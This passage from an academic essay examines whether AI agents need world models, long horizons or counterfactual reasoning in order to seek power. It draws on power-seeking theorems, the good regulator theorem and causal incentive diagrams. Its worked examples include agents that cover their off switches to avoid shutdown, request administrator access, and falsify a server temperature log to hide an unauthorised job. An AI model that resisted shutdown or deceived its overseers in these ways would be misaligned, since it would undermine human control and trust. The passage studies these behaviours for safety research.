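But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that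 wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, or something close to it. No option is better than absolute power for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goals, and almost absolute power is almost as attractive. If future systems have a good chance of gaining it, the incomplete ranking may not matter much. If they live in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life, convergence may be of little use in predicting their behaviour. Tarsney adds that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry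 about. But he doesn't argue that real systems will have anything like random goals, and he says he is unsure how much weight the larger argument for catastrophe deserves.

### Which position the theorems support

The theorems most strongly support the view that an agent needs neither a plan nor a world model when it acts, because they apply to any process that produces the right behaviour, including training that leaves only habits. But they don't show that habits *can* produce this behaviour in a complicated world, only that the behaviour would count as power-seeking, as the theorems define it, if habits did produce it.

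The theorems also support one part of the case for long-horizon planning. The tendency towards power grows with the discount factor in the hall example and in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, and disappears when the discount factor is zero. But the horizon can come from the training process, as it did for the Q-learning agent, so the agent itself does not need to look ahead.

The theorems give the least direct support to the view that modelling is decisive, because they take the states and the connections between them as given. An agent's knowledge still matters in cases where it can be incomplete, such as the environment with the hidden endings or the game that DQN couldn't explore. Carlsmith expects incentives for power to show up in the behaviour of systems that plan with strategic awareness and have problematic objectives. The theorems include no such condition but are compatible with it,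 since a real system may approach the behaviour the theorems describe by planning with a good model.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is the hardest to apply to an agent that has only habits. Their proof requires the agent to act optimally for its learned goal in states it has never visited. A Q-learning table has no useful entries for those states, so the agent would need either a neural network that generalises extremely well or a world model it can plan with.

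## Whether long-horizon competence requires a world model

A network that generalises well enough to act optimally in places it has never visited may contain a world model even if no one designed it to. Researchers have tried since at least 1970 to prove that a system can't control its surroundings well without modelling them. The 1970 proof established much less than its title claims. A newer proof shows that if an agent does well at enough different long tasks, its policy must contain the information in a world model.

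### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator whose response, together with the state of a system, determines an outcome. They counted a regulator as more successful the less the outcomes vary, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always makes the same response to the same state.

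To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. It could then make outcomes vary less by favouring whichever of the two is more common overall. A regulator that is as successful as possible can't improve this way, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without doing worse.

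Conant and Ashby called this fixed pairing of responses with states a model, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But the pairing involves no prediction. The usual illustration, which *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* also uses, is a thermostat that responds to random changes in outdoor temperature. If it always heats on cold days and cools on hot ones, it counts as a model of the weather, even though it can't predict tomorrow's temperature. A thermostat that kept the room at a constant 50 degrees Celsius would count as perfectly successful.

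Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, even in their sense of the word, and described these regulators as unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, but the model it guarantees may be trivial. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the original theorem also depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

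In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) points out that the theorem's proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so a device that simply copied the state as its response would count as a model of it. He then gives conditions under which a regulator must build a model. For example, someone who reads a weather forecast at night and only has to decide in the morning whether to take an umbrella needs to remember only yes or no. But if a colleague might offer her a bet on rain at any odds, she needs to remember the probability.

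Wentworth proves a general version of this. Suppose a regulator must store information before it knows which of many decisions it will face, and should store no more than it needs to choose well. Then the best thing to store is exactly its probabilities for the states of the system, provided that any two different sets of probabilities would call for different choices in at least one of the decisions.

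### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also starts from a wide range of tasks. It requires a world model to predict the effects of the agent's actions. A fixed response isn't accepted as evidence of such a model, since it could be the same in every state. The paper argues against the view, which Rodney Brooks defended in 1991, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations.

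Their environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. Here P(s′ | s, a) is the fixed probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, either at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has depth n. A composite goal is satisfied by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot may do better to look for the engineer.

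An agent here is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume only that it is reasonably competent. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 45 percent of the time. The assumption covers any architecture and any kind of training. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability in the environment to within a certain error.

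### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching what it does first. Suppose a door sticks, and opens on 30 percent of pushes. Someone who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving an agent the following goal. The agent must ring a bell or blow a whistle, and then push the door ten times. Its first action commits it to one of two conditions for success. If it rings the bell, the door must open at most k times, and if it blows the whistle, the door must open more than k times.

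| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Whistle |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Whistle |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Whistle |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Bell |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Bell |

As k rises, a perfect agent switches from the whistle to the bell at k = 3. The questioner divides 3 by the number of pushes and gets 0.3. This estimate is exactly right because the door opens a whole number of times on average. In general it is only close. A less competent agent may switch in the wrong place. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This allows mistakes at k = 2 and k = 3 but not at k = 1 or k = 4, so the estimate will lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

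More pushes give a more precise estimate. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one to push and one for the result, and the first action adds another, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. For goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201. Greater depth can make up for poor reliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still reveals P to within about 0.053 at depth 1,801.

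Rare events are harder to recover. On goals like these with 100 attempts, a perfect agent treats an event with less than about a 0.7 percent chance exactly like an impossible one, because the event will probably not happen even once. Richens and colleagues likewise note that an agent with a limited horizon or a non-zero failure rate may not have to learn about rare transitions. Some opportunities to gain power are rare, such as a password left in a log file, so the theorem gives little reason to think an agent must know about them.

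The proof works even if the agent is good at only about n either-or goals for each transition, rather than at every possible goal. But these goals are unusual, and few people will ask an AI system to make a door open at most seven times out of 25. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably work too, but they leave finding them to others.

### An experiment with 20 states

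Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. Their agents learned about the environment from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities across ten agents for each amount of experience.

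| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because at every level of experience they failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate for the more experienced agents, which did well on average.

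Beyond a depth of about 200, longer goals hardly reduced the error. The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, which is enough to estimate a probability of 0.2 with a typical error of about 0.03.

The agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, although the procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent known to have one. It doesn't test the more surprising case, in which an agent trained without an explicit model has acquired one.

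### What a myopic agent has to know

At depth 1, the formula divides by zero and puts no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about myopic goals, which the agent must achieve immediately after its first action. Even if an agent is perfect at all such goals, its policy is compatible with any value between 0 and 1 for any given transition probability.

To be perfect at myopic goals, an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of target outcomes. If every action in an environment has the same effects, no action is better than any other, so every possible list is correct, whatever the probabilities of those effects. Someone who has only the list therefore can't rule out such an environment.

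This construction prevents anyone from working out how large a probability is, but the list still contains information about which action is better. Suppose an agent can push or pull a door, and its list gives "push" as the best way to open it. Then

P(open | push) ≥ P(open | pull)

The two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, 0.002 and 0.001, or both 0.5, but not 0.1 and 0.9. Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can even partly determine the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's policy. This is true of each probability on its own but too strong for the two together. They themselves say in a different appendix that an agent with one-step goals only needs to know which action makes the target most likely.

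An ordering of this kind is often not enough for longer tasks. If one route out of a building has two sticking doors and another has one sticking window, the agent needs to know whether the square of the probability that a door opens is greater than the probability that the window opens. It might know that each door is more likely to open than the window and still choose the wrong route.

But an agent can be forced to have precise probabilities without a long horizon, even for events a single step away. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. An even bet reveals only which result is more likely, much as the myopic agent's list does. But if the agent must choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, its choices across lotteries with different odds reveal the probability.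 With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

The repeated attempts in the proof by Richens and colleagues seem to serve the same purpose as these lotteries, since each value of k makes the agent compare the same probability with a different threshold. So an agent needs exact probabilities when it has to make many close comparisons. Long tasks tend to require such comparisons, but short tasks with varied odds can too.

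The second theorem also concerns only what a myopic agent *must* know, and such an agent may know much more. Farquhar and colleagues' short-horizon agents had a complete model of the grid with the camera, and a language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text, before anyone gives it a long task.

### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

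A randomising agent might ring the bell 60 percent of the time and blow the whistle 40 percent. The questioner then looks for the value of k at which the more frequent choice changes. The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. With P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 attempts, the error is at most about 0.079, compared with 0.053. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that always chooses by tossing a coin has at least half the best possible chance of success, but the questioner can learn nothing from its choices.

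The result for partly observed environments is stranger, because it holds even if the agent sees nothing. The either-or goals have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and no other strategy does better. It may succeed without knowing it. Its only real decision is which action to take first, and for that it needs the door's probability and some arithmetic. Cifuentes suspects that the result could fail if slow success counted for less. It does fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes and every state looks the same.

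The goals in the original theorem are long, but they take hardly any planning. Once an agent that can see its surroundings has made its first choice, it only has to keep returning to the same place and repeating the same action. "Long-horizon competence" in the theorem therefore means choosing reliably between long tasks, rather than skill at working out a complicated sequence of steps.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. With 25 attempts, the original either-or goal has to list all 2^25, or about 34 million, possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes uses goals that offer only two sequences, such as one opening or several failures in a row. With the sticking door, the probability of three failures in a row is 34.3 percent, and of four, 24.0 percent. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one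 opening to four failures. These two choices show that the door opens between 27.6 and 31.8 percent of the time.

Nayebi relaxes a different assumption by requiring the agent to do well only on average over the goals, not on every one. This is closer to how people evaluate real systems, and it fits the 20-state experiment, where the agents did well on average but failed at some goals.

### Information that the agent may not use

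The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model but, as Richens and colleagues say, not that the agent uses that information for anything in particular, such as planning. A large enough lookup table would satisfy the theorem's conditions. The environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, so with 100 goals for each, a table of the agent's first choices would need 200,000 entries, which would easily fit on a phone. The table would make no predictions, and the questioner would have to calculate the probabilities from its entries.

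No table could cover all the goals people might set in a realistic environment, so a network would have to compress the table. Storing the probabilities once and calculating each choice from them would probably take far less space. This is a good reason to expect something like a usable model inside a general agent, but like Wentworth's argument, it relies on limited storage, which isn't part of the theorem. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out what it contains.

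The information also comes from competence at *many* goals. The Q-learning agent in the earlier example had one goal, and its choice of the hall over the closed room showed only that the hall was worth more to it, not how many doors the hall had. The cuckoo chick's behaviour reveals even less about the world beyond the nest. A system that pursues a single goal, even a very long-term one, can therefore have good habits without anything like a complete model.

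Nayebi emphasises that even a general agent has to know only about the things its goals test. An agent that could achieve any goal on a Go board would need to encode the rules of Go, but nothing about the building where its computer stands. Similarly, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents able to carry out users' requests in ordinary language must have partial world models, which make good predictions about the states and actions that matter for those requests.

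An agent can sometimes perform well while remembering very little about its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out which of several environments they are in. Suppose two buildings have identical lobbies, but the working lift is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must have a different memory when it reaches each lobby, but it needs to remember only "left" or "right". Yamin and colleagues have to add goals that test predictions about single steps before the memory contains enough to reconstruct the transition probabilities.

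The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This limits its use for questions about power, because the environment can't include a permanent shutdown or a room that the agent can never leave. The proof needs this assumption because the agent must repeat the same transition many times, which is impossible if it can't go back and try again. Giving the agent other goals might still reveal the risk of shutdown. Suppose that an action leads to shutdown 10 percent of the time and that the agent can otherwise go back and repeat it. The agent has a 53 percent chance of surviving six attempts and a 48 percent chance of surviving seven. If it had to bet on whether it would survive a given number of attempts, it would switch from survival to shutdown at seven. This suggests that the theorem could be extended to shutdown, but the published proof doesn't cover it.

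An agent's behaviour depends on what it believes, and even a competent agent can be wrong about some things. An agent that wrongly believed its off switch was broken, for example, would have no reason to stop people from using it. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent only has to be competent by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that agents need one.

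### Consequences for planning and modelling

A general agent that does well at enough long-horizon goals has the information a world model would contain, whatever its architecture, so a developer cannot build in this competence and leave out the world model. But having a world model does not guarantee competence. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could learn a good model and still do badly because it makes mistakes in planning, and a system that only makes predictions need not pursue goals at all.

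The theorem weakens the case that an agent needs neither a plan nor a world model to act. Habits can replace a world model when the agent has only a few goals, but habits that cover a wide enough range of goals contain the same information as a world model. Those habits may not be usable for planning, so someone could accept the theorem and still argue that the agent never looks ahead.

MONA trains an agent on an overseer's approval in place of later rewards. If the approval is ideal, the agent matches the best long-horizon agent while considering only one step at a time. If it did so across enough goals, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would apply, and its policy would encode the transition probabilities. That information would have come from the overseer. So long-horizon competence requires knowledge of what actions lead to, but the agent doesn't have to do the long-horizon planning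 itself.

Whether this knowledge includes power depends on the tasks. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of finishing a job with its present access. It could first ask for administrator access, which would raise its chance to 90 percent. The request has an 80 percent chance of being granted, and a refusal would leave no time to finish the job. Asking first succeeds 72 percent of the time, so it is the better choice. If the request had only a 60 percent chance of being granted, asking first would succeed 54 percent of the time, and the agent should start work at once. An agent that reliably makes the right choice as these figures vary must encode how much the access helps and how likely the agent is to get it. This is a small piece of strategic awareness, and agents will need a lot of it to manage servers or run businesses.

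The agent could use the same knowledge to avoid power. If its goal were to finish the job without administrator access, it would need to know which actions lead to that access to avoid them. The theorem applies equally to both goals and doesn't show which one an agent will have when nobody is giving it instructions.

A developer who wanted an agent that didn't understand power would therefore have to keep its tasks narrow. Shortening the horizon would reduce the agent's need for such knowledge, but wouldn't remove what it had already learned from text or other tasks. For a general assistant, it is more realistic to assume the agent has this knowledge and to work on what it does with it.

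## Whether power-seeking needs counterfactual reasoning

People often use "counterfactual reasoning" to mean both predicting what an action will lead to and working out what would have happened if a past action had been different. An agent can have the first ability without the second. An agent that deliberately prevents people from switching it off has to predict the effects of its actions, but it usually doesn't need to work out how the past could have gone differently.

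### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (Pearl, 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*).

| Level | General question | Question about an off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What goes with what? | Do operators switch the agent off more often on nights when the switch has a cover? |
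| Intervention | What happens if I act? | If I cover the switch tonight, will I stay on? |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened otherwise? | They switched me off last night. Would I have stayed on if I had covered the switch? |

Information from one level can't in general answer a question from a higher one. A shop can't learn from its sales records what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers may have faced different conditions when prices rose in the past. The shop could find out by running an experiment. But an experiment can't show how the patients who took a drug would have fared without it, because the same people can't both take the drug and go without it at the same time.

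Suppose an agent runs a job overnight and finishes it unless someone switches the agent off. Half the nights are busy, with people working in the room, and half are quiet. A plastic cover makes the switch harder to press. The table shows the chance that someone switches the agent off.

| | No cover | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Busy night | 60% | 30% |
| Quiet night | 20% | 10% |

The cover halves the risk on either kind of night. Until now, though, the staff have decided when to use it, and they have put it on for 90 percent of busy nights and 10 percent of quiet ones. An agent that reads the logs, without knowing which nights were busy, finds

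P(off | cover) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 28%

P(off | no cover) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%

The cover looks harmful because it goes with busy nights. If the agent itself decides whether to use the cover, and can't tell what kind of night it is, half of its covered nights will be busy. Pearl writes "do" for an action that someone imposes in this way:

P(off | do(cover)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 20%

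P(off | do(no cover)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%

Covering the switch raises the agent's chance of finishing from 60 to 80 percent, but an agent that relied on the logs would leave the switch alone. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where relying on the records would also lead to the worse choice. Doctors give treatment A only to the oldest patients, none of whom recover. In one numerical example, a quarter of the patients on treatment B recover, so B looks better. But if everyone received A, 40 percent would recover, compared with 20 percent if everyone received B.

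A world model that takes actions as an input can still make this mistake if it learned from records of what other people did. An agent could avoid the mistake without a world model by covering the switch on randomly chosen nights and counting how often it finishes. A Q-learning agent learns in roughly this way.

### Deciding about tonight without hindsight

The agent would learn from experiments of this kind that the risk is 40 percent without the cover and 20 percent with it. At least two hypotheses about the operators fit those figures.

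| What the operator on duty would do | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the agent off, cover or no cover | 20% | 0% |
| Switch it off only if there is no cover | 20% | 40% |
| Switch it off only if there is a cover, which looks suspicious | 0% | 20% |
| Leave it on either way | 60% | 40% |

Suppose there was no cover last night and the operator switched the agent off. In story A, a cover would have had a 50 percent chance of preventing this, and in story B it would certainly have prevented it. The agent can't learn which story is true by trying the cover on more nights, because each night it sees what happens with the cover or without it, but never both. This makes no difference to tonight's decision, because in both stories the agent has an 80 percent chance of finishing with the cover and a 60 percent chance without it.

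Carlsmith's test questions for strategic awareness are also about intervention. One is what would happen if the system tried to stop humans from turning it off. This concerns something the system could still do, so it isn't counterfactual in Pearl's sense, despite the word "would". A counterfactual question would be whether the system would still be running if it had resisted last Tuesday, when in fact it didn't resist and humans turned it off. A system could pass Carlsmith's test without being able to answer that.

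*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an exception, in which agents take account of their initial inclinations, which can carry information about things they can't observe. Suppose Ann and Ben share the night shifts at random. When Ann is on duty, the risk is 60 percent if the agent covers the switch and 20 percent if it doesn't. When Ben is on duty, the figures are reversed. The agent can't tell who is there, but some noise it has never identified inclines it to cover the switch when Ann is on duty and to leave it alone when Ben is.

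In an ordinary experiment, the risk would be 40 percent whether or not the agent covered the switch. But the risk is 60 percent when the agent follows its inclination and 20 percent when it does the opposite. Formally, the agent is asking a counterfactual question if it asks what would happen if it covered the switch on a night when it was inclined not to. But it can find the answer by noting its inclination each night before choosing at random, so even here it doesn't have to reconstruct the past.

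### What hindsight could add

Pearl suggests that humans came to dominate the planet because they could imagine alternative environments and ask "what if" questions about them. He includes both "What if I act?" and "What if I had acted differently?", so his suggestion doesn't show that hindsight in particular gave our ancestors power. Hindsight may still have helped with some related abilities.

One use of counterfactual reasoning is learning from near misses. Suppose an operator reaches for the uncovered switch, but the phone rings and she forgets about it. An agent that only counts shutdowns would record the night as safe, while one that works out what would have happened without the call would learn that it was nearly shut down. The first agent could get much of the same benefit from a model in which people who reach for a switch usually press it, so counterfactual reasoning is useful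 here but perhaps not essential.

Judging blame depends more directly on hindsight. Pearl notes that a civil court holds a defendant responsible for an injury if it probably wouldn't have happened without the defendant's actions. An agent might similarly want to know whether it lost last night's run because an engineer complained or because a manager had already decided, so that it knows whom to win over.

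Some lies also require counterfactual reasoning. Suppose an agent secretly runs an extra job on its owner's servers and then tries to falsify that night's temperature record. The server room is normally at 20 degrees, an extra job adds 3, and the weather adds or subtracts a little. The true reading is 24, so the weather must have added 1, and without the extra job the reading would have been 21. An agent that could predict only the usual temperature without an extra job would write 20, and an operator who remembered a warm night might notice.

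The agent has to work out what was special about that night, keep it fixed, and change one thing. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a test of this skill in which agents saw one sample from a small network of variables and had to say what the values would have been if one variable had been different. Many lies are easier, such as claiming that nothing unusual happened, which only requires the agent to predict whether the operator will believe it.

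### Incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to control. In these diagrams a square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its utility, and a circle for anything else that matters. Arrows show what directly affects what, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. The diagram for the off switch is

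cover the switch? → stay on? → finish the job

The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its decision can change its utility by way of X. The formal condition is that, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_(X_d) | observations] ≠ E_π*[U | observations]

The right side is the agent's expected utility under its optimal policy. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else goes as it does under the optimal policy. Here the optimal policy is to cover the switch, which gives the agent an 80 percent chance of finishing the job. If the switch behaved as though it had no cover, the chance would be 60 percent. The two sides differ, so the agent has an incentive to control whether it stays on. The cover might also scratch the casing, but the agent has no incentive to scratch it, because scratches don't affect the job.

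Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. (The argument for MONA, which cut the paths through later rewards, used the same idea.) A designer can therefore remove the incentive by breaking the path either between the decision and the switch, for instance by putting the switch somewhere the agent can't affect, or between the switch and the utility.

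The other is between the switch and the utility. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, which gives it a reason to change users' opinions. If its reward instead depends on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original users, changing their opinions doesn't increase its reward. Similarly, designers could score our agent's work plan with a separate model that assumes nobody will touch the switch.

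The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and a path means only that some set of probabilities would produce an incentive. It also doesn't show the incentive's direction, so an agent that wanted people to switch it off would have the same diagram. Designers may also want the agent to respond to the switch by stopping work when someone asks it to. Everitt and colleagues call a reason to do this a response incentive, and it requires a path from the switch *to* the decision.

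The formal condition contains a counterfactual because it combines one decision's effect on the switch with another decision's effect on everything else. The person analysing the agent evaluates that counterfactual, but the agent itself may only have found that it finishes more jobs with the cover on.

### Tests for agency and intention

The same division of labour appears in two proposed tests for recognising agents and their aims. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its policy.

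Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. The mouse is an agent because it would go left if it found out that someone had started putting the cheese mostly on the left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

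It is less clear whether a thermostat is an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which don't change until someone retrains them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses a closely related definition, in which an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every change to the environment.

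A practical way to separate the two readings of "because" in the definition of instrumental power-seeking is to change what an action does and see whether the agent adapts without retraining. Suppose an agent covers its off switch, and someone rewires the switch so that putting the cover on turns the agent off. If the agent stops using the cover once it learns of the change, it was covering the switch for the effect this had. If it keeps using the cover until its developers retrain it, the sensitivity to consequences came from the training process.

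*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related test for intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome too. Our agent covers the switch with the intention of staying on, because leaving the switch alone would be just as good if the agent were guaranteed to stay on anyway. If the cover also muffles a fire alarm, that is a side effect, because guaranteeing that the alarm would be muffled anyway wouldn't make leaving the switch alone any better. In one of the paper's examples, a robot whose task is to fetch coffee intentionally gets the beans, operates the machine and resists shutdown, because each step helps it get the coffee.

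Their full definition also depends on circumstances. In story A, the cover makes a difference only on the 20 percent of nights when the operator would have pressed an uncovered switch but not a covered one. Under it, those are the only nights when the agent intentionally keeps itself on. An observer has to answer a counterfactual question to identify those nights, but the agent never has to answer it.

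Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same path criterion as an instrumental control incentive. They also give a test for intention based only on behaviour, which checks whether the agent acts differently when an outcome is fixed. This test matches the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

They tried this version on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys first, and in its written reasoning it described this as the first step towards its goal. In one strange result, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew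 attention to the danger, but taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. It's hard to tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed without changing something else about the prompt.

### What adapting to a changed environment requires

So far, the agent has needed to know only what the cover does in one room. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that must do well after many different changes to their environment. These agents know what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. The paper proves that any agent that does this well enough must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment, which includes what affects what and with what probability. The approximation becomes exact as the agent's performance approaches the best possible.

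An observer recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's choice changes, as in the later proof by Richens and colleagues. Suppose the agent now chooses between a long job, worth 1 if nobody switches the agent off and 0 otherwise, and a short job, always worth 0.5. The off switch has no cover, and the choice of job doesn't affect what the operators do. The long job is better whenever the chance of a shutdown is below 50 percent.

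The observer first makes a fraction m of nights busy and disables the switch on the rest, so the chance of a shutdown is 0.6m. A perfect agent changes from the long job to the short one when m passes 83.3 percent. The chance of a shutdown at that point is 0.5, so the observer can divide 0.5 by 0.833 to get 0.6, the risk on a busy night. The observer then makes a fraction m of nights quiet and switches the agent off on the others, so the risk is 0.2m + (1 − m). The agent changes from the short job to the long one when m passes 62.5 percent, and from this the observer can work out that the risk on a quiet night is 0.2.

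These choices also show the direction of causation. Suppose shutdowns caused busy nights because engineers came in to investigate. Busy nights and shutdowns would still be correlated in the logs, but filling the room with people wouldn't make a shutdown more likely, so a perfect agent would ignore it.

The causal model that Richens and Everitt recover is enough to answer questions about association and intervention, but not every counterfactual question. Stories A and B give the same probabilities for every combination of cover and shutdown that anyone could impose. An agent could therefore adapt perfectly without knowing which story is true, so even this demanding kind of competence doesn't require reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

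Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a causal model. This is compatible with Dennett's competence without comprehension, because the cuckoo chick is competent only in a nest much like the ones its ancestors hatched in. Their result is for agents that can handle changes to every relevant variable, and they expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to need less knowledge. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, so the result doesn't apply to actions such as covering a switch. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

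In 2025, Richens and colleagues added that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, suppose an alarm and a door lock in a building always come on together. An agent that knows how each of its actions affects the pair can plan for any goal in the building without knowing whether the alarm triggers the lock or the lock triggers the alarm. But if someone cuts the wire to the alarm, the agent needs to know which triggers the other to predict whether the door will still lock.

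### Power in unfamiliar settings

An agent that protects its off switch only in the room where it trained could be following a habit. To protect the switch in many buildings with different wiring and staff, it would need a good causal model of at least the things that affect whether it stays on. By the same reasoning, a general ability to gain power in new places requires knowledge of what causes what in those places. A developer couldn't prevent that ability just by building a system that never thinks about the past.

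Uncertainty about causes can also make seeking power less attractive. Suppose our agent moves to a new building, where it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a cover works as before and a 30 percent chance that touching the switch sets off an alarm, raising the risk of a shutdown to 90 percent. The total risk of using the cover is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 41 percent. Leaving the switch alone still carries a 40 percent risk, so the agent should do that, or look for an alarm wire first. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops a general method for this kind of planning, in which the agent tracks both the current state and how its environment may have changed.

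Systems that plan with learned world models have had trouble with much smaller changes. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that most models' planning succeeded far less often when the test environment looked slightly different. That is some evidence that such systems would be poor at finding new routes to power, though these were small models for simple control tasks, and a system that has read about thousands of buildings might do better.

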